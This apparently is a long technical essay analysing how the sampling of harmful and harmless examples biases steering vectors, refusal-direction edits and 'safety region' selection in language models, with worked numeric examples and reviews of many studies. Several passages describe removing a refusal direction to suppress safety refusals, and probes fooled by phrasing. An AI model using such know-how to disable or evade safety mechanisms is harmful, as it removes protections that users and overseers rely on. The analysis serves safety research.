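For an edit, the size of the bias can be misleading. Take activations with only two dimensions, and let safe requests average (0, 0). Harm A makes up 70% of unsafe requests, with an average of (4, 0). Harm B makes up the other 30%, with an average of (0, 4). The average over all unsafe requests is

0.7 × (4, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 4) = (2.8, 1.2)

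and since the safe average is zero, this is also the correct difference of means. An engineer whose frame contains only harm A will get (4, 0) instead. The bias is 0.3 × [(4, 0) − (0, 4)] = (1.2, −1.2).

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 2.8/√(2.8² + 1.2²), or about 0.92, an angle of 23 degrees. Despite this apparent agreement, if the engineer projects the estimated direction out of the model, as ProFS does, only harm A changes. It moves from (4, 0) to (0, 0), where it can't be distinguished from a safe request. Harm B stays at (0, 4) because it has no component along the removed direction.

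| What the engineer removes | Distance of harm A from safe requests | Distance of harm B from safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 0), from a frame with only harm A | 0 | 4 |
| (2.8, 1.2), from a complete frame | 1.58 | 3.68 |
| Both dimensions | 0 | 0 |

The sampling frame doesn't explain every failure. In the third row, even the correct difference of means leaves harm B almost unchanged, and it does worse on harm A. Removing several directions would deal with both harms, but only if the contrast set contained harm B, so coverage is necessary here but not sufficient.

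Tests can easily miss the failure. Test requests from the same frame would give the edit a perfect score, and even a test that matches the whole population would show the average distance falling by 70%, from 4 to 1.2. The engineer would have to check harm B separately to notice the problem. These numbers are invented, and real harms probably share some of their directions, so an edit computed from one would have some effect on another, but experiments are needed to measure how much they share.

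### Who wrote the examples

Language models wrote most of the unsafe material in three collections that engineers use for edits. One of these is AdvBench, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). According to that paper, AdvBench's creators wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, showed five at a time to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without safety training, and asked it for ten more. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of safety filters, counts 521 instructions in AdvBench. The comparison also uses another collection whose makers wanted a wider range of malicious categories. AdvBench is in English, but other researchers later translated it, and *Aya Model* (2024) uses a version that includes Bengali, Hebrew, Thai, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. The translations add no harms beyond those in the few researchers' 50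 instructions and the ones a single model generated from them.

PKU-SafeRLHF is much larger, with 44,600 prompts and 265,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that one model wrote 63.6% of the prompts and a second, uncensored model wrote 14.0%. The researchers supplied guidelines and sample prompts for each of 19 categories of harm, from copyright and privacy to human trafficking and animal abuse, and asked for three prompts at a time, ranging from minor to severe. The mix of harms therefore reflects this procedure and does not measure how often users ask for each. All the answers come from three fairly small Llama-family models, which matters for any edit that uses answers as well as prompts.

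ViSU, the source of the examples for Unsafe Weights Manipulation, was made with the longest chain of models. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) started from COCO Captions, a collection of photographs with short descriptions. They assembled 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, some written by hand and some by a chatbot, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them to turn safe captions into unsafe ones. For each caption, they asked this model to add unsafe content from one of 20 categories, chosen at random. An image generator trained on explicit material then produced a picture for each unsafe caption.

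The 20 categories come from earlier work on image generators and are mostly visible things, such as blood, nudity, weapons, vandalism and obscene gestures. Fraud, disinformation and breaches of privacy have no category of their own. (Poppi and colleagues list one category as "abuse", which D'Incà and colleagues list as "child abuse".) Since every unsafe caption began as the description of a photograph, harms that don't look like a scene, such as a forged invoice, are unlikely to appear. The safe pictures are photographs and the unsafe ones are synthetic, so an edit to the image encoder may select weights that respond to synthetic pictures as well as to harm. This is an inference from how the data were made, and D'Incà and colleagues did not test it.

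Some examples in ViSU's "unsafe" half may not belong there. GPT-3.5 rated 79.1% of the unsafe captions as unsafe and a second classifier rated 80.9% as unsafe, so about a fifth may be overcoverage. The first figure is probably too high, because Poppi and colleagues also used GPT-3.5's ratings to train the model that wrote the captions.

An experiment in the same paper gives an idea of what is lost by using this frame. Poppi and colleagues put the text encoder of Safe-CLIP, their fine-tuned model, into the image generator Stable Diffusion. They tested it on unsafe captions from ViSU and on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for image generators.

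| Prompts | Unsafe images with the original CLIP | Unsafe images with Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| I2P | 35.7% | 22.2% |

The share of unsafe images fell by 86% on ViSU's prompts and by 38% on I2P's user-written prompts. Missing topics do not seem to explain the gap, because Poppi and colleagues could match each of ViSU's 20 categories to one of I2P's seven. But the wording differs greatly. GPT-3.5 rated only 13.9% of the I2P prompts as unsafe, yet they led to more unsafe images than ViSU's lurid captions did. A sampling frame can evidently cover the right subjects but miss how people write about them. This is only indirect evidence about training-free edits, though UWM learns from the same captions.

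Researchers sometimes narrow a sampling frame further. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which made the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions a standard way to steer refusal, draws 128 harmful training instructions from AdvBench and two similar collections. It excludes instructions that need accompanying context or concern copyright, both from this training data and from one of its two test sets. The training and test data share no instructions, which is good practice, but both lack requests such as "summarise this document" with a dangerous document attached.

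Combining several datasets can still leave some harms poorly covered. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) used GPT-4 to help sort examples from ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories of harm. Hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were overrepresented, while self-harm, crimes against animals and the exposure of personal data were scarce. Even with all ten datasets combined, many categories had fewer than ten usable examples, so the researchers wrote new ones to reach ten in each.

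Many safety datasets reuse entries from older ones. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, so a team that merges several collections may include the same examples more than once. About half of the 144 are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contain natural conversations between users and models. English is the only language in 78.5% of them. One dataset covers 106 languages by machine translation, and the other 143 cover 31 languages between them.

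Röttger and colleagues found that 77.8% of these datasets were created only to evaluate models. A short list of blatant requests can be reasonable for that purpose, since a model that fails on them has a clear problem. Computing an edit from the same list relies on it more heavily, because the edit is supposed to work on everything the list leaves out.

### Whether a model's own training data make a better frame

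An engineer who finds public collections too uneven as sampling frames might instead use the data that taught the model to refuse. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Genesis Steering* and compare seven datasets. They take 128 examples with a recorded refusal and 128 with a recorded compliant answer from each dataset, and compute a difference of means. Three of the datasets belong to the fine-tuning data of Tülu-3-8B, a model whose training mixture is public. As a control, they repeat everything on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was built from the same base model. Its developers have not disclosed its fine-tuning data, but none of the seven datasets is known to be part of it.

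Bodin and colleagues measure steerability, the share of test requests on which the vector, at some strength, can reverse the model's usual choice between refusing and complying without turning the answer into nonsense. The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages changes in both directions over five benchmarks, so it measures control over refusal rather than safety itself.

| Source of the examples | In Tülu's training data? | Steerability of Tülu-3-8B | Steerability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
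|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, remainder | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot | Refusals only | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the three training sets average 0.957 and the four external sets average 0.891. Bodin and colleagues conclude that a model's own fine-tuning data can improve steering. The table supports a weaker claim, because HH-RLHF, an external set, beats two of the three training sets, and most of the gap comes from Do-Not-Answer. Without Do-Not-Answer, the gap shrinks from 0.066 to 0.012, which is smaller than the variation from random sampling. When Bodin and colleagues drew ten random sets of the same size from all seven datasets combined, the scores on Tülu ranged from 0.949 to 0.981.

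The control model's results fit even less well with Bodin and colleagues' explanation that Tülu's training sets worked well because Tülu had trained on them. If that were the reason, the sets' advantage should shrink on a model that had not trained on them, but it grows from 0.066 to 0.090. Bodin and colleagues report this and accept that the sets are also effective on models that did not train on them.

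CoCoNot allows a closer comparison because Tülu's developers trained on only some of its safety requests. The vector built with refusals from that part has a steerability of 0.924, and the one built with refusals from the remainder has 0.928. The first vector is only half training data, because the compliant half of CoCoNot is not in Tülu's training data. When Bodin and colleagues took both halves from Tülu's mixture, steerability fell to 0.658, below every set in the table, so using training data did not guarantee a good vector. They don't explain the drop, but the two new halves may have differed in more than refusal.

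A simpler explanation for the table is that WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak suit this purpose, whichever model trained on them. Do-Not-Answer may be a poor fit partly because of overcoverage. For example, one of its refusals is a reply to "Can you love or hate someone?" that says an AI has no feelings, which has little to do with declining a dangerous request.

There is also a theoretical argument for training data. Bodin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the data, the difference of means points along the shortest path from one class to the other. Nothing in the proof depends on the model having trained on the data, so any dataset with the right shape would do equally well. Their second result concerns bias. Suppose a share π of the examples in one class comes from the model's training data, and the rest are foreign examples whose activations are shifted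 on average by μ_ε. Then

bias = (1 − π)μ_ε

This is the overcoverage formula again, with 1 − π as the foreign share and μ_ε as the gap. It suggests filtering out the foreign examples. Membership inference, a family of methods that guess whether a model saw a given text in training, can do this imperfectly. If the filter keeps a fraction *t* of the real training examples and a fraction *f* of the foreign ones, the bias becomes

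bias = (1 − π)f / [πt + (1 − π)f] × μ_ε

With π = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, about 22% of the original bias remains. But the derivation assumes that the filter doesn't otherwise change the average of either group. Bodin and colleagues found that it did. On Tülu, the filtered sets steered about as well as random ones. On Llama, a filter that combined several scores reduced steerability to 0.837, compared with an average of 0.943 for random sets.

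The formula also treats the average over the training data as the true value, but for a safety edit those data are just another sampling frame with its own gaps. If Tülu's developers had overlooked some kind of harm, a vector computed from their data would have zero bias by this formula and still not cover that harm.

Bodin and colleagues provide strong evidence that the sampling frame matters more than which examples are drawn from it. Vectors computed from a random third of a dataset typically had a cosine of about 0.99 with the vector from the whole dataset. Vectors from different datasets had an average cosine of only 0.76 on Tülu, an angle of about 40 degrees, so the choice of dataset turned the vector several times as far as ordinary sampling error did. Whether that choice also changes which parameters a weight edit modifies is a separate question. Yet most of these vectors scored above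 0.9, so quite different directions can control refusal about equally well on these benchmarks. The scores aren't broken down by kind of harm, so they can't rule out a failure like the one on harm B. All seven datasets are in English, and both models have 8 billion weights and the same ancestor.

### Refusals without harm

Contrast sets of harmful and harmless requests also leave out refusals unrelated to danger. A company might tell its chatbot to decline every question about its competitors, for example. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many directions it takes to control each kind of refusal. For safety refusals, they use 200 contrasts between harmful and harmless requests. For refusals in general contexts, they use 200 harmless questions, each answered twice by a model, once under instructions to refuse and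 once under instructions to help. They extract one, two, three or five directions from each set by three methods, then test whether adding those directions makes the model refuse and whether removing them makes it stop refusing.

Wang and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough to suppress safety refusals in both models they tried, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and that removing more directions added little. For refusals in general contexts, even five directions failed. Removing them had little effect on Llama, while on Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the answers less coherent. Removing the safety directions also barely affected a model instructed to refuse everything. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of refusal have different structures inside the model.

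The two contrast sets differ in more than the kind of refusal, which makes that conclusion less certain. Wang and colleagues took the activation at the end of the request, before the model had answered, for the safety set, but at the end of a finished answer for the general set. Some of the difference may therefore come from where they measured. Taking activations before the answer on ordinary requests that a model declines for ordinary reasons would help separate the effect of measurement position from the effect of refusal type. Under either explanation, a vector from AdvBench and Alpaca may control refusals of dangerous requests very well but reveal little about how the same model refuses anything else.

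## Whether different example sets pick the same parameters

Different datasets gave quite different steering vectors for Tülu, but most of the vectors still controlled refusal. Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset affects methods that select parameters. They ran four published methods for finding a model's "safety region", the parameters that supposedly produce its safe behaviour, on ten sets of examples each and compared the results.

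Earlier researchers had mostly checked that changing a region changes the model's safety and leaves its other abilities intact. Li and colleagues add a third requirement, which they call convergent identifiability. If the region is a property of the model, any reasonable set of harmful requests should lead to the same region.

### Four methods and ten datasets

Li and colleagues treat SNIP and Wanda, the two scores for individual weights, as one method. SafeNeuron works on neurons, which are whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. It measures how far the model's internal representation moves when a neuron is removed, and keeps the neurons that consistently rank near the top across the harmful requests. NLSR fine-tunes a LoRA, a small add-on to the model, and then selects the largest 20% of the LoRA's weights, so it isn't strictly training-free. SafeLayer identifies a block of consecutive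 layers.

For each method, the first of the ten datasets was the one its inventors had used, such as AdvBench for SNIP and Wanda. Li and colleagues drew the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each of these covered a mix of harms and was the same size as the original, with 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of parameters in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one.

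| Method | Models | IoU of the ten regions | IoU without parameters that ordinary tasks use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | The same four | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5 | 0.39, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| NLSR | Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

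The ranges for SNIP and Wanda also cover several cutoffs, and a looser cutoff gives more agreement. On Llama-2-7B, SNIP's IoU is 0.29 for the top 1% of weights and 0.42 for the top 9%.

The last column shows a large fall in IoU for every method. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B, for example, removing the top 2% of weights for ordinary instructions from all ten regions lowers the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. The IoU can fall only if those weights made up a larger share of the regions' intersection than of their union. So the regions overlapped most among parameters that the model also needs for ordinary work.

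The overlap is smallest for NLSR on Mistral, where almost no parameters appear in all ten regions. A change of data source can't explain this, because NLSR's original dataset also came from PKU-SafeRLHF. The cause may be that NLSR trains a new add-on for each dataset, since training can reach similar behaviour through different weights. Li and colleagues did not test this separately.

Li and colleagues could not compute an IoU for SafeLayer, which locates a block of layers in two stages. The first stage compares, layer by layer, how similar the model's activations are for two harmless requests and for a harmless and a harmful one. The two similarities start to diverge somewhere in the middle layers. Li and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with all ten datasets, so the block's rough location was stable. The second stage locates the block's upper edge by scaling the layers' weights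 up or down and counting how many harmless requests, such as "How to kill a Python process?", the model refuses. The original code for counting refusals was not available, and neither keyword matching nor a GPT-4 judge reproduced the published counts. The apparent edge also moved when Li and colleagues changed the set of harmless requests, and on Llama-3 it appeared at layers 13, 16 and 28.

### How much agreement a ten-way IoU can hide

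Li and colleagues describe most of these figures as low to moderate, and say that a method with full convergent identifiability would score exactly 1. That standard is hard to meet, because even small changes in the weights' individual scores will replace some weights just above the cutoff with others just below it.

Chance gives a lower reference point. If two regions each contain a random 3% of the weights, they share 0.03² of all the weights, and their expected IoU is about

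0.03² / (2 × 0.03 − 0.03²) ≈ 0.015

SNIP's ten-way IoU for the top 3% on Llama-2-7B is 0.33, compared with practically zero for ten random regions, so the overlap is certainly not due to chance. It need not reflect safety, though, because large weights and inputs that are large on every text would also produce agreement. A fairer baseline would be the IoU of ten regions computed from harmless requests, but Li and colleagues computed only one such region.

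The IoU also depends on the number of datasets compared. Suppose that every region has size 1, that 90% of each is a core shared by all of them, and that the remaining 10% overlaps with no other region. The IoU is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82 for two regions and 0.9 / (0.9 + 10 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47 for ten, although the core is the same size. The IoU falls because each new dataset adds its own parameters to the union, while the intersection cannot grow.

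The calculation also works in reverse. Let J be the IoU of n regions and c the share of an average region that belongs to all of them. Then

nJ / (n − 1 + J) ≤ c ≤ nJ / (1 + (n − 1)J)

The upper limit applies when each stray parameter occurs in just one region, and the lower limit when each occurs in all but one.

| Result on ten datasets | IoU | Smallest possible core | Largest possible core |
|---|---|---|---|
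| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 1% | 9% |
| SafeNeuron, Llama-3-8B, without ordinary-task neurons | 0.19 | 21% | 70% |
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B, top 1% | 0.29 | 31% | 80% |
| Wanda, Llama-2-7B, top 1% | 0.57 | 60% | 93% |

These limits follow from the definition of IoU, without assumptions about the model. Within them, the same SNIP result could come from a region that is mostly stable or one that is mostly not. Only NLSR's result on Mistral rules out a large core. Counting how many of the ten regions contain each parameter would narrow the possible core size for the other results.

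### Nine draws from one source and one from another

The IoU can level off as datasets are added without the regions having settled on a stable core. Li and colleagues tested for convergence with SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, after removing the neurons that ordinary tasks use. They started with the original dataset and added the nine draws from PKU-SafeRLHF one by one. The ninth draw lowered the IoU by only 3.3%, which looked like convergence. But when they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU by 23.7%.

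The final value is 0.19 in both cases because the overlap of ten regions doesn't depend on their order. In the first run, the original dataset had already lowered the value at the start. The apparent convergence was therefore limited to one sampling frame and didn't indicate what effect a different source would have.

The percentages also imply that the nine PKU-SafeRLHF regions had an IoU of about 0.25 before the original dataset was added. Much of the disagreement therefore existed among sets that came from one source and had almost the same average meaning, and changing the source increased it. Li and colleagues don't separate the contributions of topic, wording and length to the difference between the sources.

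### One kind of harm at a time

To see whether content matters, Li and colleagues built datasets that each contained a single kind of harm. They embedded the requests as vectors, averaged the vectors within each dataset, and computed the cosine similarity between the averages. Then they correlated the similarity of each pair of datasets with the IoU of the corresponding regions.

| | SNIP and Wanda | SafeNeuron |
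|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | 5, such as drugs and cybercrime | 12, such as privacy violation and copyright |
| Pairs of datasets | 10 | 66 |
| Correlation between similarity and overlap | 0.51–0.77 | 0.12–0.28 |

SNIP and Wanda tend to select similar weights when given datasets about similar harms, as one would expect if a gap in the frame changes the edit, but ten pairs are not many. The correlations for Wanda (0.74–0.77) have p-values of about 0.01, while those for SNIP on Llama-2-7B (0.51–0.55) have p-values between 0.10 and 0.13 and could easily be chance. Even the smaller p-values are probably too low, because each dataset appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

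Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron relies more on patterns inside the model than on the meaning of the requests. They may be right, but SafeNeuron's datasets also covered other harms and included less severe examples, so the two columns don't compare the methods under equal conditions.

### Whether there is a region to find

One explanation for the disagreement is that models have no separate safety region. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for such a region. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-aligned version and found the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter more to harmful than to harmless fine-tuning.

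Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models and kept only the part of the change that lay along the alignment directions. Training on mathematics then improved the model more than it did when they kept the part along random directions, and training on harmful answers made the model more harmful. They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this raised accuracy in mathematics from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the alignment directions from the change reduced both increases, so it did not remove the harm while keeping the improvement in mathematics.

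The result was similar for activations. Those from mathematics prompts and from two sets of harmful prompts lay mostly along the same directions, and the two harmful sets were sometimes no more similar to each other than to the mathematics set.

This is good evidence against a subspace that handles only safety. It does not rule out a useful steering vector, because two groups of activations can span the same subspace but have different averages. It also does not rule out individual weights that are specific to safety. Li and colleagues leave several possibilities open, including a region with a rough location but no exact boundary, which would be consistent with their own SafeLayer result. They present their findings as a diagnosis of the selection methods and do not deny that some of those methods have worked in particular settings.

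### Whether better methods would agree

Perhaps the regions differ because the methods are noisy. One common method trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, then selects the neurons with the largest probe weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tripwire* that a layer has far more neurons than there are prompts, so many different sets of probe weights fit the data equally well.

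Zhao and colleagues' alternative tests each neuron separately. It keeps neurons that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, applies a statistical correction meant to hold the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, and drops neurons that also respond to ordinary exam questions. They then hold the best-ranked neurons at their average activation on harmful prompts, so that the model behaves as if every request were harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, doing this with 2,500 neurons reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 0.3%, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 6.60 to 4.85 out of 10. A probe needed 10,811 neurons to reduce the success rate to 0.1%, and answer quality fell to 4.08.

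Better selection helps, but the correction accounts only for chance, not for other differences between the two sources of prompts, HarmBench and Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues report that almost every neuron differs between the two, so they also need a ranking. They do not report whether other datasets would give the same neurons.

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, and its result seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Using probes on ten models, it selected neurons with two different harmful datasets and found an average IoU of 0.902. But that IoU compares only two regions. If ten regions shared a single core that gave every pair an IoU of 0.902, and had nothing else in common, the IoU of all ten would be about 0.65. That is not far above the 0.48–0.62 that Li and colleagues report for SafeNeuron, so much of the apparent conflict could come from the number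 of datasets compared.

Behrouzi and colleagues also kept the harmless prompts fixed, which removes half of the possible variation. More surprisingly, changing only the random seed of the probe lowered the IoU to 0.768, so the seed mattered more than the harmful dataset. If both datasets used the same seed, some of the 0.902 may come from the probe's starting values rather than from the model. (This follows from the point that many probe weights fit equally well, and Behrouzi and colleagues did not test it.)

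The same problem occurs outside safety, in the search for circuits, the connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits found from random resamples of one dataset had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.561. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a scoring method whose circuits agree across samples at least as well as those from an established method, and usually better, but different prompt templates still activated different circuits. A better method can therefore reduce sampling noise, but the correct circuit may itself depend on the kind of prompt.

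### Whether different parameters can do the same job

A method could select the same parameters from every example set and still select the wrong ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested selection methods by setting whole rows of weight matrices to zero and observing what the model did. It compared simple scores with two attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to its parts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the layers, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

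In a test on ordinary text, they removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important in Llama-3.1-8B. A good method should leave perplexity low. (Intact, the two smaller Llama models in the experiment score between 13 and 17.)

| Method | IoU of selections from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed over each row | 0.981 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.934 | 139,874 |
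| Integrated gradients | 0.756 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.635 | 830 |

The two most stable methods destroyed the model, so a high IoU evidently doesn't show that a method has found the right parameters. Wanda's stability probably comes largely from the fixed sizes of the weights. All the overlaps are somewhat inflated because the 8 texts were among the 128.

Eswar and colleagues then used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each kind of harm to find rows that pushed the model towards compliance on the harmful prompts in particular, and set those rows to zero. When they zeroed the rows that LRP chose, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81% of hateful prompts and 93% of prompts about crime. When they instead zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer, it refused only 27% and 26%. The choice of rows within a layer therefore mattered, not just the choice of layer. Zeroing the rows chosen by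 average activation, one of the stable methods, reduced refusals of hateful prompts from 49% to 12%.

Selecting rows with either LRP or integrated gradients made the model refuse, but the two methods' top 1% of rows overlapped little, with an IoU of 0.03 to 0.06 compared with 0.005 for random selections. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can produce it and none has been shown to be necessary. If so, two datasets could select mostly different weights and still give equally good edits.

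Their evidence supports this only for fairly indiscriminate refusal. The edits for hate and crime raised refusals on a difficult set of harmless prompts from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and lowered mathematics accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points. The edits for medical and legal harms removed up to about 10% of the rows and left the model unable to do mathematics. Two edits that cause this much refusal can have similar scores without detecting the same harms.

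The experiment also varied the selection method and kept the examples fixed, whereas Li and colleagues did the reverse. It shows that low overlap can accompany similar behaviour, but not that the ten regions in their study were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they were. It reports that circuits found in GPT-2, a small model, under different but defensible analytic choices differed in function as well as in their parts, with almost no agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa 0.015).

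Eswar and colleagues found differences between harms too. On Qwen3-8B, the rows that LRP selected for hate and for crime had an IoU of 0.445, and those for medical and legal harms had an IoU of 0.287, but no pairing across the two groups exceeded 0.13. An engineer who used only hate and crime examples would therefore change mostly different rows from one who used medical and legal examples. Testing whether the resulting models would also refuse different requests would require editing copies of one model with regions from different datasets, then measuring refusal separately for each kind of harm. Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and actual safety to future work.

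## What the safe examples cancel out and protect

Harmless examples influence an edit as directly as harmful ones, although most comparisons of the parameters that an edit selects vary only the harmful examples. The harmless examples serve two purposes, and a set can serve one well and the other badly. They act as a control group, because subtracting their activations or dividing by their scores cancels whatever the two classes have in common. They also indicate which abilities the edit should leave alone, and are often the only evidence a method has of them.

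### How the source of the examples enters the edit

The factor model behind ProFS, the method that removes toxic directions from the weights, assumes that the two sentences of a pair share their context, so subtraction cancels it. But many contrast sets contain no pairs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) contrasts 128 harmful requests from four collections, including AdvBench, with 128 random instructions from Alpaca. *Topological Steering* (2026) uses 416 AdvBench requests and at least 512 Alpaca instructions.

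To describe such unrelated pools, the shared context has to give way to a source term. Let s(x) list the attributes that a request x has because of where it came from, such as its topic, length, wording and style, and let the columns of C be the directions in which the model represents them. For a harmful request x and a harmless request z:

h(x) = a(x)μ + Bf(x) + Cs(x) + u(x)

h(z) = a(z)μ + Cs(z) + u(z)

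As before, μ represents common words and punctuation, B holds the harmful directions, f gives their amounts and u is noise. With many examples the noise averages out, and the difference of means becomes

v̂ ≈ (ā₊ − ā₋)μ + Bf̄ + C(s̄₊ − s̄₋)

where the bars mark averages over the harmful (+) and harmless (−) examples. The last term is the average difference between the sources, and it stays the same however many examples the engineer adds. Statisticians call this confounding: the label and the source vary together, so the calculation can't separate their effects.

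A difference of means only requires the class averages to match, so length cancels without any pairing if half the requests in each class are long and half are short. ProFS requires a match within each pair, because it uses the difference within the pair and ignores its sign. A mismatch that averages out to zero across pairs still makes the rows of its table longer in that direction, and a large enough mismatch could rank above toxicity. Ratios of importance scores can also be confounded by mismatches. An input that is large on long texts will have a high unsafe-to-safe ratio if the unsafe texts happen to be longer.

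Some invented numbers show how this leads to errors. Suppose harm moves an activation by 2 along one axis, and AdvBench's phrasing moves it by 3 along another. AdvBench requests then lie at (2, 3) and Alpaca instructions at (0, 0), so v̂ points along (2, 3). A harmless request phrased in AdvBench's style, at (0, 3), lies 2.5 units along this direction, while a harmful request in everyday wording, at (2, 0), lies 1.1 units along it. An edit that amplifies activations along v̂ would therefore push the harmless request further towards refusal than the harmful one.

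### Evidence that wording gets in

Experiments with probes, which classify requests by a model's activations, suggest that real models behave somewhat like this example. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, such as AdvBench and Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same two datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each harmful request with something innocent, keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They also had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless versions. The results below are for three models, with Alpaca as the harmless training set and either AdvBench or HarmBench, a similar dataset, as the harmful one.

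| Test requests | Right answer | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Original harmful requests | Harmful | 98.6–99.5% |
| Harmless content, original phrasing | Harmless | 20.6–36.5% |
| Harmless content, new phrasing | Harmless | 82.7–100% |

When requests kept their phrasing but lost their harmful content, the probes still misclassified most of them. Changing the phrasing corrected most of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases and have no access to the model. They were 84% to 100% accurate, so the harmful and harmless collections are easy to tell apart without any concept of harm.

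The probes failed in the opposite direction too. After training on Alpaca and a set called ForbiddenQuestions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 99.4% accurate on held-out requests from those sources, but recognised only 0.5% of HarmBench requests and 0.4% of AdvBench requests as harmful. A probe that was merely guessing would get about half of them right. This one put nearly all of them on the harmless side, perhaps because AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of commands while the harmful requests in its training data were questions. (Wang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.)

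This is strong evidence about probes but indirect evidence about edits. A classifier can rely on whichever feature separates the two classes most cleanly and neglect the rest. A difference of means contains every feature in proportion to its average difference between the classes, so it includes the direction for harm, mixed with the others.

### Matched examples

The obvious remedy is to choose harmless examples that differ from the harmful ones only in being harmless. Researchers have tried this in several ways, but each leaves some other difference between the two sets.

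| Contrast | What the two sides share | What can still differ besides harm |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and Alpaca | Mainly the language | Topic, length, wording, style |
| ViSU captions | The scene and much of the wording | Habits of the model that rewrote the captions |
| ViSU pictures | The general scene | Photographs against synthetic images |
| ProFS sentence pairs | The opening words | Topic and tone of what follows |
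| One request with two kinds of reply | The whole request | Everything that separates a refusal from a compliant reply |

In ViSU, a safe caption about people riding bicycles down a busy street is paired with an unsafe one in which they collide with something. UWM averages over each class separately, so it doesn't use the pairing directly, but the pairing makes bicycles and streets about equally common in both classes.

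The sentence pairs used in ProFS are less closely matched than the factor model assumes. In the samples that Uppaal and colleagues print, the two sentences typically share a few opening words and then differ. Both sentences in one pair begin with a television advertisement, but one features a president's son and the other a rapper. Another pair is about netball associations, and its supposedly toxic sentence contains nothing offensive. Differences in subject matter that don't cancel out might explain why the third and fourth singular vectors in GPT-2 corresponded to general topics.

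The non-toxic sentences may also be partly machine-written. Uppaal and colleagues describe them as extracts from Wikitext-2, which dates from 2016, but one of the samples mentions "President Trump's son", and Trump took office in 2017. A model probably continued Wikipedia text to produce both the toxic and the non-toxic sentences. If so, traces of machine-written prose would mostly cancel and be less of a problem than the description of the data suggests.

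Writing safe examples carefully by hand doesn't guarantee that they match the harmful ones either. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how harmful examples in a prompt affect a model's answers, using hand-written safe snippets that match the harmful ones in topic and register. But the safe snippets are about half as long (17 to 18 words, compared with 33 to 34), so a further test had to remove that difference.

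### The same request with two replies

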